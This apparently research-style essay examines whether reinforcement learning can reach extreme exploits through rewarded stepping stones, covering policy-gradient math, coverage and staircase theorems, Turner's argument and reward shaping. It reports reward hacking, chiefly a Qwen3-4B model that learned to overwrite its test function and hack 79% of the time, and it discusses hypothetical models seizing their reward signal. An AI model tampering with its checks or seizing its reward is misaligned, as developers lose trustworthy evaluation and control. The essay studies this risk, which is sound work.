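# Rewarded stepping stones and whether reinforcement learning can reach strategies far from its starting point

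## The question and the argument behind it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. AI developers use it to improve language models at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where another program can check the answer. These checks are imperfect, and a model sometimes learns to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Mild cases are common. People disagree about whether ordinary training could also lead to extreme cases, such as a model seizing control of the system that computes its score. One argument for optimism concludes that it mostly could not, because too little of the intermediate behavior would be rewarded.

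*Steering RL Training* (Aria Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows the mild version in a small experiment. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, and rewarded it when its code passed the tests. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the code, `run_tests()`, but not the fact that the model could replace it by writing its own function of that name. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts. It found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and after training it hacked 79% of the time. Some of its replacement functions returned without checking anything, and others checked only a few answers that the model had written into them. When the team closed the loophole and trained on the same problems, the rate stayed at about 0%.

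Training can move a coding model from honest attempts to tampering with its tests, at least when the tampering takes a few lines of code. If the scoring program ran on a separate machine, the model would have to find it, gain permission to change it, make the change, and leave the results looking normal. Could training on coding problems produce this behavior in a model that almost never does anything like it?

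### What training strengthens

A *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions. For a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and therefore to every possible complete answer. The *prior* is the policy before reinforcement learning begins, usually a model already trained to predict large amounts of text. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, generated by sampling from the policy. Each rollout then receives a score, called the *reward*.

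An *exploit* is a behavior that earns high reward without doing what the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the red block over instead. The paper also describes an extreme, hypothetical case of the same behavior, in which a very advanced system hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

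The usual training methods for language models belong to the *policy gradient* family. In the Qwen experiment, the model writes 16 rollouts for a LeetCode problem. If four pass the tests and receive a reward of 1, while twelve fail and receive 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing rollouts are 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the field generally call this difference the advantage. The algorithm then makes small changes to the network's internal numbers so that the tokens of the passing rollouts become more probable and those of the failing ones less probable. The altered policy writes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. Wong and colleagues ran 200 such steps with a batch size of 256.

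This calculation gives the same push to a rollout that passed by solving the problem and one that passed by replacing the tests. If all 16 rollouts earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no push. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of the method, since learning on a problem stalls when the group contains no correct solution.

Qwen's hack was within reach because, at a rate of 0.09%, a batch of 256 rollouts should contain a hack or an attempted hack about once every four steps, so the algorithm soon had something to strengthen. A *distant strategy*, by contrast, is so improbable under the prior that direct sampling is not expected to produce it within the training budget. Suppose an exploit takes five moves, and the policy makes each one 1% of the time after making the previous ones. The whole sequence then occurs on average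 once in ten billion rollouts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with similar loopholes, totaling about 19.3 million rollouts. The chance that even one of those rollouts would show the five-move exploit is about 0.2%.

Even when a policy does sample an exploit, the starting probability doesn't fully determine whether or how soon hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues measured when at least half of the rollouts in a training step were hacks, and found that a policy with a higher initial rate could take substantially longer to reach that point than one with a lower rate. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem also mattered. More rollouts could make hacking take over sooner, presumably because a rare hack then has more chances to appear. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit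 research group EleutherAI, reports many variations of reinforcement learning in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

### The argument in five premises

The optimistic argument is about distant strategies. It needs one more term. A *stepping stone* is an intermediate behavior that makes some further behavior much more likely to be sampled. The argument then runs:

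1. Training reinforces only behavior that the policy has sampled.
2. Extreme exploits are long, and very improbable at the start.
3. Each update shifts probability only toward behavior close to what the policy has just sampled.
4. So training reaches a distant strategy only through a chain of rewarded stepping stones.
5. For extreme exploits, such a chain is usually missing.

The conclusion is that many small updates, however they compound, will not lead to extreme exploits.

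Premise 1 is close to a description of the algorithm. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) says in almost the same words that the policy can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled, so poor exploration limits what it can learn. The paper treats this as a drawback because its aim is for models to find better solutions to mathematics problems, whereas the optimist counts the same limitation as a safety feature.

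Premise 2 extends a difficulty that already affects honest work. When a checker returns only pass or fail, correct answers may be rare, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) identifies exploring a large space of responses as the main difficulty. An exploit with many parts should be rarer still. But the relevant probability is the total across all the texts that express the exploit, and there could be an enormous number of them.

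That makes the number hard to measure. In a separate study of early signs of reward hacking, EleutherAI draws the optimistic inference that a run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the hack rate is so low that the run's entire output would almost certainly contain no hack. To estimate such rates, the researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning about exploits, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how improbable those opening words were. At the first checkpoint, their estimate was about 100,000 times too low. Most of the exploits they found early on involved no reasoning about exploits; the model simply happened to write code that beat the checker. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong version of the exploit. They used supervised training on examples of exploits, so the exact figures may not carry over to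 reinforcement learning.

Premise 3 draws on how developers keep updates small. Lambert explains that PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, caps how much credit an update can gain by moving an action's probability away from its previous value. Some training setups also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model, although many recipes for training reasoning models now omit that penalty. These methods limit how fast probabilities change, but the premise also requires that the behavior whose probability rises *resemble* the behavior that earned the reward. It does not define resemblance, which could refer to the text or to what the text does. Two programs can do very different things even when they share most of their text, and the same plan can be carried out by very different texts.

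Premise 4 is inferred from the first three, and premise 5 is a claim about the tasks and scoring rules that developers use. If both are right, a developer could tolerate some mild reward hacking without much fear that it would grow into something worse. This matters because loopholes are hard to eliminate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

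### Help, necessity and absence

People who discuss stepping stones often conflate three claims: that rewarded intermediate behaviors help, that they are necessary, and that they are absent on the way to dangerous strategies.

The claim that rewarded stepping stones help is modest. It means that a model reaches a difficult strategy sooner, or more often, when some behaviors along the way are also rewarded. One can accept this and still think the model would have reached the strategy without those rewards. The argument above doesn't list this claim as a premise.

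Premise 4, the claim of necessity, takes different evidence. If a model masters a hard task after practicing on easier ones, the easier ones may well have helped, but showing that the model needed them would require training it without them on the same budget and seeing it fail. Even that failure would rule out only the routes available in that experiment. The claim also has to specify a budget, because a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so unlimited sampling would eventually produce any exploit by luck. "Necessary" therefore has to mean necessary for a strategy to be *reachable*, meaning that a given training process can attain it within a stated budget.

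Premise 5 is that rewarded stepping stones are absent. No theorem about learning algorithms can establish this, because it depends on which behaviors particular environments reward. Checking it would require examining the training tasks to see which behaviors on the way to, say, attacking a scoring program score above average.

The optimist's argument depends on two claims, that training can reach extreme exploits only through a chain of rewarded stepping stones and that such chains are absent. If chains are necessary but often present, training should reach some of these exploits, and if models can get there without a chain, its absence is little comfort. Evidence that intermediate rewards help is the easiest kind to collect, but it doesn't decide between these positions.

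### Reward for a step and reward for a rollout

A step can be rewarded in training even if the scoring rule gives no points for that step. GRPO, the policy gradient method in the Qwen experiment, gives one advantage to the whole rollout and applies it to every token, including those in the setup as well as the ending. If "rewarded stepping stone" meant only a step that earns points itself, chains of rewarded steps would be very scarce, since hardly any scoring rule gives points for finding out where the tests are stored.

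Suppose the policy that scores 0.25 on average begins some of its rollouts by listing the files in the test directory, and these rollouts average 0.40. Listing files earns no reward itself, but training will tend to make it more frequent because the rollouts that contain it score above the policy's average. If those rollouts averaged 0.15, training would tend to make it rarer, and a small bonus for listing files would not reverse this unless it raised their average above 0.25. So a stepping stone counts as *rewarded* when the rollouts that contain it score higher, over their full length, than the policy's current average.

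Some methods do give each token its own credit. PPO, as Lambert describes it, does this by training an additional network to estimate how good the position is at each token. The credit still depends on the reward the rollout is expected to receive, so a setup step that raises the expected reward gets credit even if it brings no immediate reward.

When an exploit has several parts, which parts training reinforces depends largely on how the rollout ends. If the policy samples the complete sequence even once and is rewarded, the update strengthens every part, including those that would have been useless alone. If it samples only the first steps, the update strengthens or weakens them depending on whatever reward the rest of the rollout earns. For example, a model that looks for the scoring program and then solves the problem honestly gets full reward, so both behaviors become more frequent.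 A model that reaches its length limit while still searching, without writing a solution, becomes less likely to search.

The Qwen experiment contains something like the first of these. After training, in another 14% of cases the model gave a correct solution and also supplied its own test function. The correct code would have passed the real tests, so replacing them earned no extra reward, but the replacement still shared the credit for the solution. Wong and colleagues saw attempts to overwrite the tests rise alongside the outright hacks during training. The outright hacks probably also made these attempts more common, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from shared credit alone.

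### Turner's argument from limited exploration

The exploration part of the argument goes back to a 2022 post by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argued against the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning will come to want reward itself and will therefore seize control of its reward signal (wireheading).

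One support for that expectation comes from convergence theorems, which state conditions under which a learning algorithm must end up with the best possible policy for a given reward. Turner's example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be enormously rewarding to take. After enough rounds, that value reaches the agent's current situation, and the agent sets off to get the drug.

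Turner replies that real learners don't meet the conditions of these theorems. People's learning doesn't force them to try every drug, and a machine that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Practical agents explore only a small part of what they could do. Turner concludes that they won't explore wireheading either, so the theorems "don't apply even a little—even in spirit."

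The passage clearly relies on premise 1, and a footnote comes close to premise 3. Turner suggests there that updates most easily follow lines of thought the network already has. For example, an animal that runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. This kind of closeness depends on concepts, so a single update might lead to behavior that looks quite different on the surface. The passage contains no version of premise 5, since Turner doesn't go through the intermediate behaviors on the way to wireheading and consider whether they would be rewarded.

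Turner also addresses the possibility that an agent presses the reward button by accident while exploring early in training, and the algorithm then makes further presses more likely. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model what pressing it would do. By then, Turner expects, an agent that cares about putting away trash, for example, would refuse to press the button because doing so would change what it cares about. This separate reason for optimism depends on the agent's foresight and existing goals, while the five-premise argument depends only on what the policy happens to sample.

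In a 2023 note, Turner limits the post's scope to policy gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as PPO. Turner also acknowledges not having yet tried to analyze what changes when the agent starts as a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, replied in the discussion under the post. Christiano argued that limited exploration could plausibly lead an agent to learn "complete the task" instead of "get reward" only if the two coincided perfectly in practice, which is an extremely strong condition. Scoring rules make mistakes on ordinary attempts, so even a policy that never goes near the reward button will meet cases where the answer the grader scores highest isn't the best one. In those cases, aiming at the grader earns more reward. Lukas Finnveden gave the example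 of a model being trained from human feedback that can almost always do slightly better by working out which action will get the highest rating. OpenAI now uses the term *reward-seeking* for this kind of behavior, in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

Steve Byrnes defended the importance of exploration. He argued that in an agent's first examples, reward and task completion may correlate closely enough that it comes to value completing the task. If it later understands its own situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where the two diverge, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Finnveden thought this plausible where reward and task diverge only in rare and extreme situations, such as when the agent seizes the reward signal, and less plausible where small divergences are always present.

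## How policy updates compound and when they stall

A small mathematical model shows why stepping stones matter to policy gradient training. Suppose a strategy consists of k decisions, and the policy gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Each decision has its own *logit*, a number that training adjusts up or down to change the probability of getting that decision right. A logit of 0 gives 50%, and a logit of −4.6 gives 1%.

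Suppose also that only the full sequence earns a reward, which is 1. The average reward is then J = pᵏ. Policy gradient training raises each logit in proportion to how fast J would grow if that logit rose. Raising a logit increases the probability of its own decision at the rate p(1 − p), and that probability is one of the k factors in J, so J grows at the rate (J/p) × p(1 − p) = J(1 − p). With five decisions at 1% each, J is one in ten billion, and the gradient for each logit is 99% of that.

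These pushes compound because each one raises p slightly, which raises J and makes the next push larger. If the updates are continuous and follow the exact gradient at a learning rate of 1, then p grows at the rate pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)², and escaping from a small starting value takes about 1/(k × pᵏ) units of time. For the five decisions, that is roughly 2 billion units. About 97% of that time passes while p rises from 1% to 2%, so the success rate would look flat for almost the whole run and then jump suddenly.

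Now suppose the policy receives a reward of 1 for each completed stage, so that it is rewarded for getting the first decision right, again for getting the first two right, and so on. The gradient on the first logit becomes about p(1 − p), or 0.0099, a hundred million times larger than before. The first decision becomes fairly reliable after about 100 units of time. The second decision then starts with roughly the same gradient as the first did and takes about another 100 units, and the whole strategy takes about 500. Part of the gain comes from making the total reward five times larger, but with a reward of one fifth per stage, learning the whole strategy would still take only about 2,500 units.

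Rewarding some of the stages gives a result in between:

| What earns reward | Most decisions the policy must add before the next reward | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Only all five decisions | 5 | 2 billion |
| The first two, then all five | 3 | 350,000 |
| Every completed stage | 1 | 500 |

In the middle case, the policy learns the first two decisions in about 5,000 units and spends nearly all the remaining time on the last three, so the longest unrewarded stretch accounts for most of the learning time. The starting probabilities also matter a great deal. If the policy started at 10% on each decision instead of 1%, it would need only about 26,000 units even without stage rewards.

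The model also exposes a weakness in defining a rewarded stepping stone as one whose rollouts beat the policy's average. Even when only the full sequence pays, rollouts that get the first decision right average p⁴, or one in a hundred million, against one in ten billion for the policy as a whole. The first decision therefore counts as rewarded, and training does strengthen it, but far too slowly to matter. Premise 4 of the optimistic argument, that training needs a chain of rewarded stepping stones, is interesting only if "rewarded" means rewarded by a useful margin. (If getting the first decision right *lowered* the average score, the push would point the wrong way, which is the problem of valleys that a later section takes up.)

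### How general the slowdown is

The same slowdown appears in standard test problems for reinforcement learning. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyzes an agent that must walk along a chain of H + 2 positions, with four actions at each position and a reward only at the far end. If the agent picks the right action less than a quarter of the time at every position, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4), which is about one trillionth for H = 100. Many of the higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the reward don't help much. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021), Li, Wei and colleagues constructed problems in which plain policy gradient is even slower, despite exact gradients and a starting policy that seems favorable.

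These results apply to particular algorithms, and others do better on the same chain. *MADE* (2021) reports that adding a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random makes training converge quickly when the gradients are exact. Some older algorithms keep a table of every position and deliberately visit the ones they know least about. They solve the chain with a manageable number of samples, but no such table could hold all the texts a language model might write.

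The natural policy gradient is a more instructive exception. It rescales each update to correct for how rarely the policy reaches a position, so the last decision on the chain gets a full-sized update even though the policy almost never gets there. The decision before it comes next, and the number of updates needed doesn't depend on the number of positions. This resembles the value iteration in Turner's example, which carries the drug's value back from the other side of the world. Both methods depend on knowing what an action is worth in situations the learner hasn't reached. An agent that learns from its own samples would have to reach the end of the chain to learn what actions there are worth.

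A developer also cannot make up for tiny gradients by raising the learning rate. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025) proves that training with pass-or-fail rewards converges below a certain step size and collapses above it. The threshold depends on response length and success rate.

### Shared parameters

The toy model's largest simplification is that every decision has its own logit. In a neural network, the same parameters influence very many decisions, so an update made for one changes the others.

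Sharing a single logit across all five decisions doesn't help much by itself. The logit would receive five pushes instead of one, which would cut the learning time from 2 billion time units to about 400 million. But suppose the same logit also governed a decision in another training task, where the right choice immediately earned a reward of 1. The policy would then learn it in about 100 time units, and the five-step strategy would become common even though none of its stages had earned a useful reward. The toy model excludes sharing across tasks by construction, but this may be the most important possibility for language models, which developers train on many tasks at once.

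Sharing parameters across situations can also slow learning. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) works out the exact learning dynamics for a policy that faces two situations, each with a different right action, and has one parameter that affects both. As in the toy model, the gradient for each situation is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is now the success rate in that situation. At first, learning the right action in one situation makes the right action in the other less likely. By the time the policy has mastered the first situation and the gradient there has vanished, its success rate in the second is so low that learning nearly stops. With eight situations, the time needed to escape each successive plateau grew exponentially.

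Schaul and colleagues also trained the same policy by supervised learning, showing it the right action each time, and the plateaus disappeared. With supervised learning, the gradient is proportional to 1 − J, without the factor of J that makes policy-gradient updates small when success is rare. In the toy model, a decision that starts at 1% takes about 108 units to reach 50% by policy gradient and about 6 by supervised learning.

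*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task is to start from one of d possible states, apply L instructions in order and report the final state. The network can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly, but it has not yet learned which instruction to read at which step. It earns reward only for a correct final state.

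Huang and colleagues proved that policy gradient training works for short sequences. Beyond a critical length, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with the length L, even though reward isn't exponentially rare. The untrained network reaches the right final state about once in d attempts, but nearly all of those successes are lucky guesses that carry almost no information about which instruction to read. Supervising every step solves this problem, as does mixing short sequences with long ones under conditions that a later section covers. Occasional reward may therefore not be enough for a policy to improve unless the rewarded attempts also contain the behavior that would keep earning reward.

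### Groups with no signal

With exact gradients, a policy moves toward a distant strategy slowly, but the gradient toward it never quite reaches zero. Language model training estimates the gradient from samples, so the push toward the strategy disappears when no sample earns the reward. If the first of the five decisions were rewarded on its own, about 92% of batches of 256 rollouts, the size used in the Qwen experiment, would contain at least one success. If only the full sequence were rewarded, a success would appear about once every 39 million batches.

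At a learning rate of 1, a single success would raise each logit by about 1 and the chance of the full sequence about 130-fold, though still only to one in 77 million. The next success would come much sooner and the one after that sooner still, so more than 99% of the expected wait would come before the first.

GRPO, the method in the Qwen experiment, also divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which gives rare successes larger advantages. A success has an advantage of about 1.7 when 4 of 16 rollouts pass and about 3.9 when only one does. When none passes, every rollout's advantage is zero.

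This is common in practice. In Zhang, Han and colleagues' *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), more than 35% of the problems gave no advantage signal during training runs with models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. When the researchers compared two versions of GRPO during training, the version with more all-fail problems at a given point tended to score lower on tests (correlation −0.86), though this can't show how much of the difference the missing signal caused.

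Other methods have the same problem, though less abruptly. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards for its responses vary little, whether those rewards are all high or all low. This also holds for PPO. The standard optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, but prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

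A model may even get worse at problems that give no advantage signal if its training penalizes drift from the starting model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test with mathematics problems on which 512 rollouts had all failed or all succeeded. Because these problems gave no advantage signal, the drift penalty dominated the updates.

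Developers have several remedies, but most don't make a distant strategy easier to find. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists methods that resample these groups, predict which prompts will be uninformative and skip them, or build an advantage from the policy's uncertainty about each token. Zhang and colleagues sampled additional rollouts until one succeeded, which increased the share of problems with at least one success by 26%. Extra sampling helps if the policy succeeds once in 50 attempts, but not if it succeeds once in ten billion. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the group's average with an estimate that is never exactly 0 or 1, so that all-fail groups produce some update. Such an update can push the policy away from what it just did without indicating what would work better.

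*TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps instead. Among sixteen failed rollouts, one may have gotten four of five steps right, but it gets the same score as the others if only the final result is scored. Scoring the steps makes the problem more like the toy model with stage rewards.

Groups in which every rollout succeeds give no signal either. In this case, called *saturation*, the current behavior already earns full reward, so training can't select anything better. Saturation offers some protection against exploits. If a model solves a problem honestly in 15 rollouts and hacks the tests in the sixteenth, all 16 get the same reward and the hack isn't reinforced. If the 15 honest attempts fail, the lone hack gets an advantage of 3.9. A rare exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly.

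*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* gives evidence of this in mathematics. The researchers trained models on one problem at a time, including problems that the starting model had failed in all eight of its attempts. Some of these hard problems improved the model, but many damaged it. The damaging ones often rewarded a shortcut, such as answering "40" to a geometry question with no reasoning. The policy also had to move much further from its starting point to earn high reward on a hard problem than on an easier one. As *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out, an update on a hard problem rests on very few successful rollouts, often just one, so its effect depends heavily on what those rollouts contain.

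Saturation may also let training strengthen other behavior. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that once the likely, well-rewarded tokens approach 100% probability, their updates shrink, and prolonged training can begin to raise the probability of tokens that were unlikely at the start. This could move a policy some way from its prior, but only if the policy samples those tokens and they earn more reward than the alternatives.

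### How much the base model has to know already

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how much a better algorithm can ease the search for distant strategies. The limit applies to a whole class of algorithms and depends on *coverage*, which measures how much probability the base model (the prior) already puts on the responses that the best policy would give.

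The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, across all possible responses, between a response's probability under the best policy and its probability under the base model. If the best policy gives some response half the time and the base model gives it once in ten billion, the coefficient is at least 5 billion. Under the theorem, unless an algorithm scores a sizable fraction of all possible responses, the number it must sample is at least on the order of the coverage coefficient or exp(R/β), whichever is smaller. R is the range of the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model.

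The second quantity appears because the best policy is the one with the highest reward after subtracting the drift penalty, which limits how far that policy can depart from the base model. If the five-decision strategy earns a reward of 1 for the full sequence and 0 otherwise, the best policy would use it at least half the time only if β were below about 0.043. With a stronger penalty, even unlimited training wouldn't make the strategy the usual behavior.

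The proof uses a single hidden response that earns the high reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until this response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient. Or it can search for a setting of the policy's parameters that makes the response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, no other method is much more efficient.

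The assumptions are fairly restrictive. All the policies, including the best one, must be "linear softmax" policies, which reweight the base model's probabilities using a linear function of fixed features. This roughly describes a network in which training changes only the last layer. The algorithm can sample from any policy in the class, but it learns a response's features only by sampling that response. The simple form of the bound also assumes a large number of features.

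The bound is on computation, not on the number of scored responses. Foster and colleagues describe an existing algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar responses and so needs few scored ones, however poor the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm comes close to the computational bound.

This theorem is about the best theoretical support the optimist has for premise 4, but it applies only when the algorithm gets no hint of the hidden response before finding it, there is only one prompt, and no other task teaches any part of the answer. Under those conditions, the base model's probability of producing the response determines how hard it is to find. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real exploit is hidden in this way, which is the question premise 5 addresses.

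### Staircases and leaps

The most exact results on the effect of the hints themselves come from supervised learning, where the learner sees the correct output for every input and so never has to find a success by chance. It may still see no sign of progress until it has learned several parts of the target.

Suppose a network receives d numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and must predict a target that depends on only three of them, without knowing which three. If the target is the product x₁x₂x₃, knowing x₁ or even both x₁ and x₂ doesn't help predict it, because x₃ is still equally likely to flip the sign or leave it unchanged. The network has to find all three variables together. If the target is instead x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, x₁ alone predicts part of the output, so the network finds it first. It then needs only one more variable to find x₁x₂, and one more after that to find x₁x₂x₃.

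In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) tested a longer version with 30 inputs and a product of ten of them. A five-layer network learned the full staircase, from x₁ up to the ten-variable product, with almost no error, picking up the terms from shortest to longest. The same network with the same settings made no meaningful progress on the ten-variable product alone.

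A year later, *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gave a condition that separates the two kinds of target. The target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. For very wide two-layer networks that see each example once, this condition is necessary for learning with a number of examples proportional to d. It is also nearly sufficient, because it fails only for special combinations of coefficients that a random choice would almost never produce.

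The paper's examples show that an easy term helps only if it leads to the hard one. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fails the condition because neither of the first two terms helps the network find x₃ or x₄. But x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ meets it, even though the first four terms are unrelated, because the network can learn each variable separately and then combine all four in a single step. If exploits work similarly, the "chain" in premise 4 is too narrow, since a model might learn the parts separately, in any order, wherever each happens to be rewarded.

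Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then measured how much a missing step slows learning. The *leap* of a target is the largest number of new variables the learner must find at once, when the terms are in the most favorable order. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. For a leap of L, the number of training steps grows roughly as d to the power L − 1, or in proportion to d when L is 1. With d = 100, and ignoring constants, the staircase takes about 100 steps and the product about 10,000. A product of ten variables would take about 10¹⁸ steps, and adding the product of the first five as an extra term would reduce that to about 10⁸.

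This general rule is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved it for a representative set of targets with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a somewhat modified training procedure. They also trained a network on a target with leaps of 4, 4 and 5 after the first variable, and its error followed the expected pattern of long plateaus and sudden drops. As in the toy model, the largest gap takes up most of the training time.

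The necessity result is the kind of evidence that would support premise 4, but it depends on the number of training steps. The network needs intermediate terms to learn x₁x₂x₃ in a number of steps proportional to d, but can learn it without them in d² steps. The analogy with reinforcement learning is also limited. In the staircase, the number of steps needed to cross a gap grows as a power of d, and every example carries some information about the answer, whereas a policy that never samples a success learns nothing from its rollouts. When a policy has to find a strategy by its own sampling, crossing a gap probably takes more steps than these results suggest.

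### Three measures of distance

So far "distant" has meant improbable under the prior. Two other natural measures are how far the network's weights have to move and how many new skills the model has to learn. The three measures can differ very widely.

In the toy model, moving one decision from 1% to 50% means raising its logit by 4.6. The straight-line distance in logit space is about 10 for five separate decisions and about 15 for ten, while the probability of getting every decision right under the prior falls from one in 10¹⁰ to one in 10²⁰. If the ten decisions share one logit, the distance in weights is only 4.6 and the model arguably has one new skill to learn, but the prior probability is still one in 10²⁰.

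A short distance in weights can be hard to cover, because the learner also has to find the right direction. In the construction behind the coverage theorem, every policy lies within a distance of 1 from the base model, but the search is hard because there are so many directions to try and nearly all of them look equally useless.

The size of a change in probability depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. Foster and colleagues point out that a policy that at most doubles the probability of each token can still raise the probability of an H-token response by a factor of 2 to the power H, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens. They give an algorithm whose computation depends on the probability ratio per token instead of the ratio for the whole response, provided that the best policy has the linear softmax form at each token. The algorithm has to be able to restart from the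 middle of earlier responses, which ordinary training on complete rollouts doesn't do.

Skills are the hardest of the three to count. The leap gives an exact count for sums of products, but there is no agreed unit for language models. A small count also doesn't guarantee fast learning. The transformer that Huang and colleagues studied could already carry out every instruction and only had to learn which one to pick at each step, but its gradient was exponentially small on long sequences.

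The optimistic argument switches between these measures. Premise 2 is about probability, while the limits on update size behind premise 3 apply partly to probabilities and partly to the weights. The conclusion that training needs a long chain of stepping stones follows only if both premises use the same measure. For example, a model might learn from ordinary programming work to inspect and edit whatever file is blocking its task. This could be one new skill that requires only a modest change in the weights, but it would make many long exploits more likely at once, including some that no rollout had come close to.

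## Reward shaping and its side effects

In the toy model of the last section, rewarding every completed stage cut the learning time from about 2 billion units to about 500. Adding reward for intermediate progress is called *shaping*, a term borrowed from animal training.

### Successive approximations

The psychologist B. F. Skinner first shaped an animal's behavior by hand in 1943, when he and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word "shaping" first appeared in print in a 1951 article by Skinner, which explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives the dog food whenever its head rises above that line. When the dog does this often, the trainer picks a higher line.

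A writer for *LOOK* magazine was skeptical, so he brought Skinner a young Dalmatian named Agnes and asked him to make her run up the wall. Skinner taped stripes to the wall and rewarded jumps to higher and higher stripes. Agnes was running up the wall within 20 minutes. If Skinner had waited for her to run up the wall before giving any food, he would probably have had nothing to reward. But Agnes sometimes reached the lowest stripe by chance, and once she did so regularly, she sometimes reached the next one.

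These are rewarded stepping stones, chosen by someone who knew the goal. The number needed depends on what the animal already does. Peterson points out that Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and doubts that every breed could have learned the trick so quickly. The stripes may also have helped Agnes learn. Skinner meant them as marks for his own use, but the photographs suggest that she was using them as targets.

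### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the idea, and an early attempt became the standard example of its risks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A beginner that keeps falling over will almost never reach a distant goal, so they also rewarded the agent for riding toward it. They did not penalize riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point, because it collected reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing as it circled back.

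Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, reduces the problem to a row of five positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Every move costs 1, except the final step into the goal, which earns 100. Starting from the left-hand end, the direct ride earns 97. Adding a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier moves toward the goal raises this to 106, but it also makes it profitable to move right and then left again:

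| Added reward | One round trip (right, then left) | Direct ride to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 97 |
| +3 for moving toward the goal | +1 | 106 |
| +3 for moving toward it, −3 for moving away | −2 | 106 |

In the middle row, one more round trip always increases the agent's total reward, whatever it does afterward, so the best policy never finishes. Looping increases the total only when the bonus exceeds 2. A bonus of 1 would be harmless here because a round trip would still reduce the total by 1.

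An agent can find this exploit without an unlikely sequence of moves, because even a policy that moves left and right at random earns the bonus on about half its moves from the first rollout. The designers added the bonus to make a distant strategy reachable, but they accidentally created an exploit very close to the starting policy.

### Bonuses that cancel

The last row of the table avoids the problem, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

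F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The theorem states that, for any function Φ, exactly the same policies are optimal with the added reward as without it.

A path of three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, shows why. With discounting, the added rewards are:

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
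- second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
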